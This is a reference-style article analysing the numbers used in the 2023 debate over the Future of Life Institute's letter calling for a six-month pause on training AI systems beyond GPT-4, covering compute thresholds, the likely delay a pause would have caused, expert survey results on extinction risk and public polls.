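# Quantitative claims in the 2023 debate over a six-month pause on giant AI experiments

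## The open letter, the debate that followed and the quantities at issue

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Its signatories asked all organisations that build large AI models to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a language model, that same month. The letter set off a debate that lasted for the rest of 2023, at first in newspapers and on blogs, and from September in a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good.

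Supporters and sceptics both estimated the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, by which most of them meant human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They also estimated how much a pause might reduce that probability, how many lives and how much prosperity would be lost through delay, and how far computer chips would improve during the pause. Most of these figures came from rough calculations, and the result usually depends mainly on a single assumption.

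### What FLI asked for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every key developer. If the labs could not arrange one quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Most AI work could continue. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) states that the request concerned a very small number of developers and did not affect systems already on the market.

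A ban on anything "more powerful than GPT-4" requires a measure of power, and FLI suggested training compute. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, of which a large model has billions, until its outputs fit a huge body of examples. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Among models of similar design, those trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and a very large training run needs so many specialised chips that an outsider might notice it. But compute is only a proxy for power. As training methods improve, developers get a better model from the same number of operations, so a fixed limit allows more capable models every year.

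The letter proposed two uses for the six months. The labs and independent experts would write a shared set of safety protocols, audited by outsiders and strict enough to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". In parallel, developers would work with policymakers on new regulators for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, certification, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to deal with economic and political disruption. Within days, FLI conceded that this policy work would take longer than six months, and said it hoped the pause would direct political will towards it. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who was the letter's best-known academic signatory, made a similar point at FLI's press conference. He warned that six months would not be enough "but we have to start somewhere",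 according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the Quebec institute he founded.

The Future of Life Institute did not base the six-month period on a calculation. That period and the GPT-4 threshold are the only quantities in its request. It gave no probability of catastrophe, no estimate of the losses from a six-month pause, and no test for ending the pause beyond confidence that a system's effects will be positive and its risks manageable. Other people supplied those figures later, often for a policy quite different from the one in the letter.

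FLI's staff wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, with Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, and with the heads of several AI-focused NGOs. The other signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign. Albergotti (2023) reported in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* that Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and FLI's president, helped lead the effort. The signatories who made headlines were Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Others included the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the psychologist Gary Marcus and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI was itself an AI developer.

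Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. Two days later Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, claimed over 30,000. FLI's page showed 31,810 in August 2026, so if the newsletter's figure was right, more than nine in ten of the names arrived in the first few days. The early list was unreliable because someone shared the letter on social media before FLI meant to publish it, and pranksters added people who had never signed. FLI then tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list. The total is decent evidence that many people were worried but poor evidence that they wanted this particular pause, since some signatories said openly that they wanted something else.

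### From March to October 2023

FLI dates the letter 22 March, and the press reported it on 29 March. That day, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who by his own account had spent twenty years trying to get the industry to take the danger seriously, published a reply in TIME. He thought a six-month pause was better than nothing but refused to sign because the letter asked for too little. He wrote that it had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman intelligence safe could reasonably take at least half as long. That is at least thirty years, or sixty times the length of the proposed pause, though Yudkowsky did not make this last calculation himself. His rough estimate is more an analogy than a derivation, because nothing ties the time needed to solve a safety problem to the time it took to develop the capabilities. He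 called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and for a ceiling on training compute that would fall as training methods became more efficient. He was also willing to enforce the moratorium by airstrike on a rogue data centre.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who was spending the year at OpenAI, challenged the letter in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*. He put four questions to the signatories, two of them about quantities. He asked why the pause should last six months rather than six weeks or six years, and when anyone would know that the risks of pausing had come to exceed the risks of carrying on. A friend who had signed answered the first question by saying that GPT-4 had made academics' papers on the safety of ChatGPT obsolete within months, and that the academics would like to finish the next batch, from which Aaronson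 drily concluded that six months was just enough time to meet the conference deadlines.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought six months was a reasonable guess at a period both acceptable and useful, since six weeks would be too short to accomplish anything and nobody would agree to six years. He supported the letter but expected it to slow progress very little, because labs could keep collecting data and refining their methods during the pause, then train a next model that was six months late but nearly six months more advanced. He valued the precedent, since developers who had once coordinated on something small might do so again when it mattered.

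Mowshowitz collected other replies from that week. The economist Tyler Cowen objected that regulation seldom works as intended, that temporary measures tend to become permanent, and that China would gain. Leopold Aschenbrenner doubted that a six-month pause would achieve anything and feared that a false alarm now would weaken a real one later. Robin Hanson, also an economist, saw little risk but said that only an indefinite pause could ensure safety, one of the few points on which he and Yudkowsky agreed.

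No lab paused. When the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published statements from signatories in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), where Marcus complained that there had been much talk and no new laws. A year after the letter, FLI's executive director, Aguirre (2024), judged in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. But he credited governments with a burst of activity, including an American executive order, a 28-country declaration at the first AI safety summit and the European Union's AI Act.

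The September debate on the EA Forum was smaller and more technical. According to the index page of *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism announced it on 8 September, and the main posts appeared between the 16th and the 25th. David Manheim's "What's in a Pause?" and Nora Belrose's "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire" were posted within minutes of each other on the 16th. Matthew Barnett's "The possibility of an indefinite AI pause" followed on the 19th, and the last of the main posts was "Aim for conditional pauses", by an anonymous researcher at a major lab. A few more posts followed in October. There was little direct debate, and most of it took place in the 167 comments under Belrose's post.

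### Five positions and an absent one

On 10 October the Forum carried *Pause For Thought*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander (2023). He found that the participants disagreed on what "pause" meant but roughly agreed on what a successful one would involve: a ban on models above some level of training compute, such as that of GPT-4, with governments monitoring high-performance chips at home and refusing to export them to countries that did not take part. He sorted the participants' views into five positions.

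- Simple pause: the labs stop now, for six months or some longer fixed period.
- Surgical pause: the leading labs stop just before AI becomes dangerous, and for no longer than their lead over less careful rivals allows.
- Regulatory pause: governments halt the largest training runs until they have an agency, on the model of the US Food and Drug Administration, that can vet new systems.
- Total stop: governments ban the development of frontier AI for as long as they can make the ban hold, because a sufficiently capable system might fool any regulator or be dangerous even to test.
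- No pause: development continues at its present rate, because interrupting it would do more harm than good.

The first position is the letter's, and the organisers could not find anyone to defend it. Alexander called the letter a compromise so watered down that nobody really supported it, although people signed it to show support for one or another of the positions it compromised between. This was true of the Forum debate but slightly overstated for the whole year, since Mowshowitz had defended the six months in March, though mainly as a rehearsal. The lack of support for a six-month pause explains why many of the numbers quoted for or against "the pause" describe a halt lasting several years, decades, or indefinitely. Holly Elmore, who was organising protests for a pause, told Alexander that its supporters mostly wanted a long one, and that he had taken the distinction between a "mere"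 pause and a regulatory one from opponents of a pause.

Alexander gave two reasons why a simple pause might leave the world worse off than before. One is overhang, meaning hardware and methods that accumulate unused during a pause and that developers can exploit all at once when it ends. Suppose labs are not allowed to train anything above GPT-4's level. Chip makers keep producing faster and cheaper chips, and researchers keep finding better training methods, though perhaps more slowly without large models to try them on. The gap between the best model a lab could build and the best it is allowed to build grows each month. When the ban lifts, the labs close that gap in one jump. Without a pause, they would have advanced in steps, with a chance to find and fix problems in weaker systems along the way. Mowshowitz accepted the mechanism but thought it would be a worry only in a pause much longer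 than six months.

The other reason is that a developer who pauses loses some of its lead over those who do not. If careful developers are the most likely to comply, the pause slows them while their rivals catch up. Alexander weighed both harms against one benefit, more time to learn how to control AI systems and to prepare for them socially and politically.

### Four quantities and one comparison

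During the debate, Belrose persuaded Manheim that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values. If that is right, it should be possible to identify those predictions. Any calculation for or against a pause needs four quantities, but hardly any participants stated all four.

Pass-through is the number of months by which advanced AI is delayed for each month of pause. It is one if the whole field shifts back by the length of the pause, and close to zero if the labs do their preparatory work during the pause and catch up afterwards, as Mowshowitz expected. It could even be negative. Jessica Taylor, one of the critics in his round-up, thought large language models were a distraction from the research that would lead to human-level AI, in which case stopping work on them might bring human-level AI sooner.

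Risk reduction per month of delay is how many percentage points one month's delay takes off the probability that AI ever causes a catastrophe. It depends on how people use the month. Supporters of the surgical pause expect a larger reduction from a month late in development, when safety researchers have advanced models to experiment on, than from a month in 2023.

The harm from each month's delay in getting advanced AI includes deaths that new medicines would have prevented and lost economic growth. Alexander also counted exposure to other dangers, such as engineered pathogens, that advanced AI might help avert.

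The last quantity is harm from side effects, meaning the damage a pause does other than through delay. It includes the jump from an overhang and the loss of a lead. Belrose listed several others, including illegal labs that rent hardware abroad and an exodus of the least cautious researchers to countries without a ban.

In words, a pause is worth having if the risk removed by the delay outweighs the cost of the delay and the side effects together. Write *m* for the length of the pause in months, *p* for pass-through, *r* for risk reduction per month of delay, *c* for cost per month of delay and *h* for harm from side effects. The condition is then:

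*m* × *p* × (*r* − *c*) > *h*

None of the participants wrote down the inequality, which this reference uses to compare their numbers. It works only if *r*, *c* and *h* are in the same unit, such as percentage points of catastrophe risk. In that unit, *c* is the extra risk that someone would accept to have advanced AI a month sooner. Manheim's remark about values no longer holds at this step, because two people with identical forecasts can still disagree about how many present lives a small reduction in the chance of extinction is worth.

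If side effects are negligible and a pause does delay advanced AI, whether it is worthwhile depends only on *r* and *c*, not on its length, and it breaks even when the two are equal. If pass-through is close to zero, the left side is too, and the answer depends on the sign of *h*. Mowshowitz and Alexander's real disagreement over the six-month pause was about that sign. Both expected little delay, but Mowshowitz counted practice in coordination as a side benefit, which makes *h* negative, while Alexander counted overhang and lost lead, which make it positive. Overhang enters twice, since a rapid catch-up after the pause both shrinks the delay and causes the jump.

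The formula weights every month equally, whereas the idea behind a surgical pause is that some months matter more than others. *h* also probably grows with *m*. Those who start a pause cannot be sure how long it will last. Barnett argued that a pause might last longer than its planners wanted, and pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously has to consider a range of values for *m*, including some far above the planned length.

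## What six months and "more powerful than GPT-4" would have stopped

The letter's signatories assumed that, without a six-month pause, developers would be training systems more powerful than GPT-4 between late March and late September 2023. If there were no such training runs, a pause would have delayed nothing. Developers publish little about their training, so checking this assumption requires outside estimates, but these are good enough to narrow the answer considerably.

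### Turning "more powerful" into a number

In its FAQ of 31 March, the Future of Life Institute suggested that the pause could apply to runs above some threshold of training compute, but it gave no figure. The same FAQ describes the request as a pause on models "larger" than GPT-4, which is a different measure. Size usually means the number of adjustable values in a model, and a small model can take more compute to train than a large one if it is trained on more data. The natural reading is that the threshold was GPT-4's own training compute.

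OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 21 trillion trillion operations. There are two direct ways to make such an estimate. The first is to multiply the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of words or word fragments in the training text, then by about six, the usual number of operations per value for each word or fragment. The second, which Epoch used for GPT-4, is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice and the length of the run. Epoch notes in *Estimation*, its guide to the database, that papers often do not report the inputs plainly. It gives each estimate a confidence level and rates the one for GPT-4 "low-precision".

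Estimates for GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, show how wide the margin can be. Epoch AI thinks its final run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Assuming the chips achieved 35 per cent of that, the run took between 1.1 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (this reference's calculation). But Epoch's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5. That figure comes from a third method, which Epoch uses when it knows too little about the hardware or the data. It estimates a model's compute from the compute used by models with similar benchmark scores. When Epoch tested the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and sometimes by as much as five.

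Epoch also labels its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet "low-precision", and gives it a margin of about a factor of three either way. The same margin for GPT-4 would give a range of 0.7 × 10²⁵ to 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Inflection-2.5 provides a partial cross-check. Its developer, Inflection, said it trained the model with 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute. Epoch assumes the model took at least 10²⁵ FLOP, because it beat a predecessor that took that much. If both the statement and the assumption are right, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is close to Epoch's estimate.

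The threshold was roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but in March 2023 only OpenAI knew that with any confidence. A rival that wanted to comply would have had to guess, unless OpenAI disclosed a figure it regarded as a trade secret.

The length of the pause is easier to interpret but harder to justify, because FLI admitted that its wider reforms would take longer. Alexis Hunt, commenting under Aaronson's post, preferred 18 months, which Hunt considered long enough for a government to work out a coherent response and short enough to force it to do so. Hunt argued that governments would miss a shorter deadline, extend it, and then have no reason not to extend it again. FLI was also asking the whole industry to agree on audited safety protocols in less time than OpenAI had spent checking one model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that the company had spent "well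 over six months" testing GPT-4 and fixing problems after training finished, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*.

### Altman's reply and the charge of uselessness

Altman answered the letter on 13 April 2023, by video link to an event at MIT. He said that it lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). An earlier version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) reports his later denials. On 16 May he told the Senate that OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 within six months. That period ran to mid-November, almost two months after FLI's pause would have ended. In June he said that the company was still looking for the ideas it needed and was "nowhere close" to starting.

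Altman had an obvious interest in saying this, and there was some evidence against him. In February, analysts at Morgan Stanley had inferred from Nvidia's graphics chip sales that GPT-5 was already in training. But nothing OpenAI released later suggests he was lying. The company announced that it was training a successor to GPT-4 in May 2024, fourteen months after the letter (Nover, *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*).

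But his denial covered only a model called GPT-5. OpenAI could have trained a model moderately stronger than GPT-4 under another name without contradicting him, and some readers suspected at the time that it would do so.

Alexander later generalised the point in *Pause For Thought*, writing that most people expected the companies to need more than six months of preliminary work before their next big training run, so a six-month pause would be useless. This work means collecting data, installing chips and running smaller experiments to decide how to build the large model. None of it breaks a rule against training anything above GPT-4's level. A lab with seven months of preparation left could therefore comply with a six-month pause and still start its next run on schedule.

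Altman also complained that FLI had left out other work that raised its own safety issues. AIwire (2023) quoted him as saying that OpenAI was "doing other things on top of GPT-4." The Decoder took him to mean plugins, which let GPT-4 search the web and run code. A threshold on training compute would not restrict these. Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar point about plugins, which OpenAI had added less than two weeks after releasing GPT-4. He thought that if the model was dangerous at all, it would be in combination with such tools.

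### The runs that fell inside the six months

Release dates are a poor guide to what a pause would have stopped. Altman's remark about testing means OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by September 2022, but it didn't release the model until March 2023. By the same reasoning, any model released during the six months had probably finished training before the pause would have begun, and a model in training during those months would have appeared between autumn 2023 and the following spring.

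The table lists the main candidates, with compute estimates from Epoch. The last column is this report's inference from release dates, training data cutoffs and what the companies said at the time.

| Model | Announced | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | In training between 22 March and 22 September 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 | No |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.05 | Probably, at least in part |
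| Inflection-2 | November 2023 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.5 | Perhaps the start of the run |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 | Yes, for some or all of the run |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.8 | Perhaps the start of the run |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 | Probably not |

Only Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google's largest model of that generation, was both in training during the proposed pause and clearly above the threshold on Epoch's central estimates, which put its training compute at more than double GPT-4's. Google said at its developer conference in May 2023 that Gemini was still in training. If GPT-4's true compute is near the top of its margin of error, even Gemini Ultra falls below the threshold.

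GPT-4 Turbo is a borderline case. Its training data runs to April 2023 and OpenAI announced it that November, so at least some of the training happened between those dates. But Epoch inferred its compute from benchmark scores, a method that is typically off by a factor of two, so the estimated 5 per cent difference from GPT-4 is not meaningful. OpenAI sold it mainly as a cheaper and faster GPT-4. If the pause had been in force, OpenAI itself would have decided whether the model was more powerful than GPT-4, because nobody else had the figures.

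Inflection-2 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus were below the threshold. Lowering it to 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half of GPT-4's compute, would have covered both but made little difference, because most of their training probably took place after the pause would have ended in September.

Alexander's objection therefore holds for OpenAI, the letter's most prominent target, which had no large training run to stop. It doesn't hold for Google, which was trying to catch up and did have one. The Decoder already expected Gemini later that year, but the commentary on the letter was mostly about GPT-5.

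The threshold would have affected more developers had it come later. GPT-4 was the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and no other company announced a model that exceeded its estimated compute until nearly nine months after its release. By mid-2025 Epoch had identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and could not rule out another 22. The 14 of those 33 with estimates above GPT-4's come from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and two Chinese developers, whereas Mowshowitz had counted "at most four" places in the world that could have trained such a model during the proposed pause.

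Hardware has outgrown the threshold even faster. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 the largest site could complete more than twenty runs of GPT-4's size every month. At that rate, it could complete more than 120 during a six-month pause. Lee expected another site to complete more than 225 a month by the end of 2027.

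The European Union's AI Act still adopted a similar threshold, using 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Epoch AI's forecast of how many models will exceed such thresholds warns that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

Compute has also become a worse proxy for power. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* reports that the final training run of OpenAI's flagship model used less compute than its predecessor's. OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 once experiments are included, since Epoch cites a projected rise in the company's research computing budget from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A rule based only on the final run would not count those experiments. If someone had called in early 2025 for a pause on anything "more powerful than GPT-4.5" and measured power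 the way FLI suggested, the pause would not have covered GPT-5.

### How much delay six months would have bought

None of the participants estimated how much of the pause would have turned into delay, but the dates allow a rough estimate. Suppose that everyone complies and that preparation continues during the pause. A run already under way when the pause starts is then delayed by the full length of the pause. A run due to start *t* months into a pause of *m* months is delayed by *m* − *t* months, and a run due to start after the pause is not delayed.

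OpenAI's next run clearly above the threshold was probably the one for GPT-4o, in late 2023 or very early 2024. That puts *t* at eight months or more, so a six-month pause would not have delayed the run. For Gemini Ultra, the delay depends on when training began, which Google has not said. If it had begun by 22 March, the pause would have delayed the model by six months. The delay would have been shortest if Google had started training as late as it could and still announced the model on 6 December. Assuming a 90-day run, the low end of Epoch's range for GPT-4.5, and one month of testing, training would have started by early August, and the pause would have delayed it by about a month and a half.

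Estimating the whole field's delay from one lab's requires an assumption about how much each lab affects when advanced AI arrives. If only the leader matters, and OpenAI was the leader, then holding up Google delays nothing and pass-through is zero. If all four of Mowshowitz's labs contribute equally, a delay of 1.5 to 6 months at one lab delays the field by 0.4 to 1.5 months, a pass-through of 0.06 to 0.25. Counting GPT-4 Turbo as a forbidden run that lost the full six months raises the upper estimate to 0.5, but this is generous, since a cheaper GPT-4 brought advanced AI little closer.

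A range of zero to a quarter seems fair, and the lower half is more likely. Google would have kept improving its methods while it waited and made up part of the lost time. Mowshowitz pointed out that labs could also have used the idle chips on existing models. Anyone who multiplies a monthly harm or benefit by six to judge the letter's request therefore overstates the total by a factor of at least four, whether they are a sceptic counting the lives lost to delay or a supporter counting the risk removed.

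Pass-through also rises with the length of the pause. A lab can keep preparing for its next training run during a pause, so it loses time only after it is ready to start. For a lab that is eight months from its next run, pass-through for a pause of *m* months is 1 − 8/*m* when *m* is greater than eight. That gives a third for a one-year pause and 87 per cent for a five-year pause, before allowing for any rapid catch-up when the pause ends. The low figure for the letter's six-month pause therefore does not apply to the much longer pauses that most participants in the Forum debate had in mind.

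### Coordination as the purpose

Supporters replied that a pause could help AI labs coordinate, and some had made this argument before anyone raised the objection. FLI's FAQ described the "central hope" as getting companies that were racing each other to stop and coordinate on safety. It suggested that the labs might want a pause but feel unable to stop alone, in which case a joint public commitment would relieve the pressure. As a precedent, it cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted experiments on recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. Mowshowitz, who valued the pause as a rehearsal, thought the main obstacle to coordination was often doubt that others would take part.

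On this view, low pass-through is an advantage. A promise that requires little sacrifice is easier to make, and if the labs keep it, they learn that their rivals keep promises too. But the pause would have burdened the labs unequally. OpenAI was ahead and could have signed without changing its plans, while Google would have had to interrupt its attempt to catch up. FLI's assurance that six months was too short for anyone to overtake the pausing labs would not have reassured Google, which was already behind.

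The labs did not make even a promise that would have required little of them. Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, but he did not commit to holding off, and rivals can't rely on a description of current plans as they could on a commitment. The side benefit in the inequality, which Mowshowitz hoped for, depended on compliance. Because the labs did not pause, there was neither a rehearsal nor a precedent.

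The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote in *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* that a pause "never materialized" and that the race between companies had if anything intensified. FLI claimed that the letter had nonetheless succeeded in starting a worldwide conversation about the dangers of AI. Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted people to feel safe asking whether to slow down. In FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and FLI, said he had supported the letter to make experts' growing fears public and to see how people responded.

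There is evidence from the time that this aim was real, which matters because organisers who miss their stated goal have a reason to claim a different one afterwards. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post who had seen the drafting from the inside wrote that one hope was to create common knowledge of how many people feared whatever came after GPT-4. The same commenter expected 100,000 signatures, about three times as many as FLI eventually collected.

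It is harder to tell whether the letter influenced governments. FLI pointed to a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. These all came after the letter, but also after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had alarmed politicians independently of FLI. By September, instead of asking companies to stop, FLI wanted governments to register large concentrations of computing power, require audits of powerful systems and license their deployment. Aguirre complained that the companies acknowledged a possible need for a slowdown but were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how" it might happen.

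## Survey figures cited for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's letter contained no probability of catastrophe and no evidence that the public wanted a pause. That spring, supporters cited survey figures for both, saying that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction from AI and that most Americans favoured a six-month pause. Neither figure is badly wrong, but the first is based on the answers of 162 people, and public support for a pause ranges from about half to four-fifths depending on how pollsters ask.

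### Where the 10 per cent came from

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, spread the claim about researchers together with Yuval Noah Harari. The claim comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run prospects of AI. AI Impacts lists a New York Times essay by the three among the survey's notable citations.

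Between June and August 2022, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, a response rate of 17 per cent. To keep the questionnaire short, it gave each person a random selection of the questions, and as a result some questions were answered by far fewer than 738 people.

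One question was about the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist at some point and divide a total probability of 100 per cent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5 per cent and the mean was 14 per cent. Of those who answered, 48 per cent gave that outcome a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 25 per cent gave it zero.

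"Extremely bad" could include many outcomes short of extinction. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) explains that the group added two narrower questions to check, and put them to different random subsets of respondents. Both asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". When the stated cause was "future AI advances", the median of 149 answers was 5 per cent. When it was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", the median of 162 answers was 10 per cent.

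A median of 10 per cent means that at least half of the answers were 10 per cent or higher. The loss-of-control question is therefore the most likely source of the popular claim, although someone could have rounded the 48 per cent from the broader question to "half".

Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more probable than extinction from AI by any route, so the two medians can't both be right. AI Impacts suggests that the gap may be noise between two small groups, or that respondents may have found a specific story more believable than a general one, a well-known error of judgement. Noise would be enough to explain the gap. By this reference's calculation from the medians and the number of answers, at most 74 of the 149 people who answered the general question (49.7 per cent) can have said 10 per cent or more, compared with at least 81 of the 162 who answered the loss-of-control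 question (50 per cent). People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so one or two changed answers can move the median from 5 to 10. Anyone who cites only the 10 per cent median is relying on a difference that may depend on one or two respondents.

### From 162 answers to a whole profession

Half of the 162 machine learning researchers who answered one survey question saw at least a 10 per cent chance of humanity losing control of AI, with extinction or something comparably permanent as the result. The shorter claim that "half of AI researchers see a 10 per cent chance of extinction" generalises from those respondents to all AI researchers and leaves out the outcomes other than extinction.

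One way the popular version changes AI Impacts' question is by leaving out disempowerment. It therefore excludes a future in which people survive but never again decide anything important, which the original question covers. This matters little for the argument about a pause, because most participants in the debate counted permanent loss of control as a catastrophe anyway.

The more serious change is generalizing from the people who answered to the whole profession. The 162 who answered are less than 4 per cent of those AI Impacts contacted, though most of the other 576 respondents were never shown the question because it went to a random selection. A random sample of 162 has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, which is wide but not enough to reduce "half" to a small minority.

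The main weakness is that the 83 per cent who did not respond may differ from those who did. Suppose that half of all respondents would have said 10 per cent or more. If non-respondents were only half as likely to say so, the share among everyone contacted would be 29 per cent. With no assumption about non-respondents, it could be anywhere from 9 to 91 per cent (this reference's calculation). Both extremes are implausible, but the claim about "AI researchers" depends on an assumption about non-respondents that those citing it did not mention.

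Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that critics of the earlier surveys complained chiefly that there were too few respondents to represent the field. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the larger 2023 survey left out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI ethics, even though AI Impacts had recruited from more conferences than before. Including them would probably have lowered the figure, since many researchers in that field regard talk of extinction as a distraction from harms AI already causes. But two specialised conferences would probably not have changed the overall result much.

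AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods mainly addresses the suspicion that worried researchers were more eager to take part. The invitation obscured the topic, and the questionnaire's opening page described a study of progress in artificial intelligence that would take around 15 minutes. The group paid respondents (in 2022, it offered $50 in the final round), announced the survey in advance and sent many reminders. Few people dropped out once they had started.

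Respondents could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction, which is a good answer to the charge that people who fear it selected themselves. It is a weaker answer to the possibility that researchers with strong views about the speed of progress are more willing to spend fifteen minutes on forecasts and also see more danger. A larger sample would not fix this bias if the same kind of person declines each time.

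### What the later survey changed

The same team repeated the survey in 2023 with researchers who had published in six venues instead of two. It drew 2,778 participants, almost four times as many as in 2022. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The 2022 result was therefore not a fluke of the small sample. But "half" is at the top of the range, and "nearly four in ten" is equally accurate for a different wording of the question.

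A researcher can expect AI to go well and also see a one-in-ten chance that it ends in disaster, without contradiction. In 2023, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 48 per cent of that group still gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad one. In 2022, respondents had on average put 50 per cent on the two good outcomes and 31 per cent on the two bad ones.

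The figures have also been fairly stable. The median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5 per cent in both 2016 and 2022, although the mean rose from 9 to 14 per cent. A separate team asked researchers a similar question in 2019 and got a median of 2 per cent.

Stable answers can still be inaccurate, and there is reason to doubt that these are considered forecasts. In 2023, respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047. They put the even chance of all occupations becoming fully automatable at 2116, 69 years later, though the two events should be much the same. If a change of phrasing can shift the expected date of human-level AI that far, an estimate of 5 or 10 per cent for what happens afterwards deserves a wide margin. The answers are good evidence that a large minority of researchers take the danger seriously, but they cannot reliably distinguish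 a danger of 10 per cent from one of 2 or 30.

### The polls on a six-month pause

The claim that the public supported a pause began with a YouGov (2023) poll of 20,810 American adults on 3 April 2023, less than a week after the letter made the news. YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause on certain large-scale systems, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Sixty-nine per cent were in favour (41 per cent strongly and 28 per cent somewhat), 13 per cent were against, and 18 per cent were unsure.

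With more than 20,000 respondents, sampling error is well under one percentage point, but the wording of the question may have influenced the answers. Respondents were told that many important people wanted a pause, and why, but not that anyone disagreed. They also had to guess what "some kinds of AI development" meant. The question didn't mention GPT-4 or training compute, or explain that the products they already used would stay on the market.

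After criticism on social media, YouGov ran an experiment between 7 and 11 April in which it randomly assigned 1,000 adult citizens to one of three wordings. The first didn't mention the letter, the second repeated the original text, and the third added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that could bring "enormous social and economic benefits". Support was 57 per cent for the first wording, 61 per cent for the second and 60 per cent for the third. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least among the versions it had tried.

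That is a fair reading, but the experiment was too small to detect a moderate effect. The largest difference between versions was 4 points, and with about 333 people per version, chance is an unlikely explanation only for differences of more than 7 points (this reference's calculation).

The largest shift in YouGov's results occurred between two polls that asked the original question in the same words. Support was 69 per cent on 3 April and 61 per cent about a week later, a drop that sampling error alone would rarely produce. The second poll covered only citizens and changed the order of the questions. Respondents to the first poll had just considered whether AI would become more intelligent than humans, while respondents to the second had worked through nine possible causes of human extinction, including nuclear weapons, asteroids and an alien invasion. AI may have seemed less urgent by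 comparison, or the news may have faded a little. Either way, the 69 per cent figure was probably a high reading.

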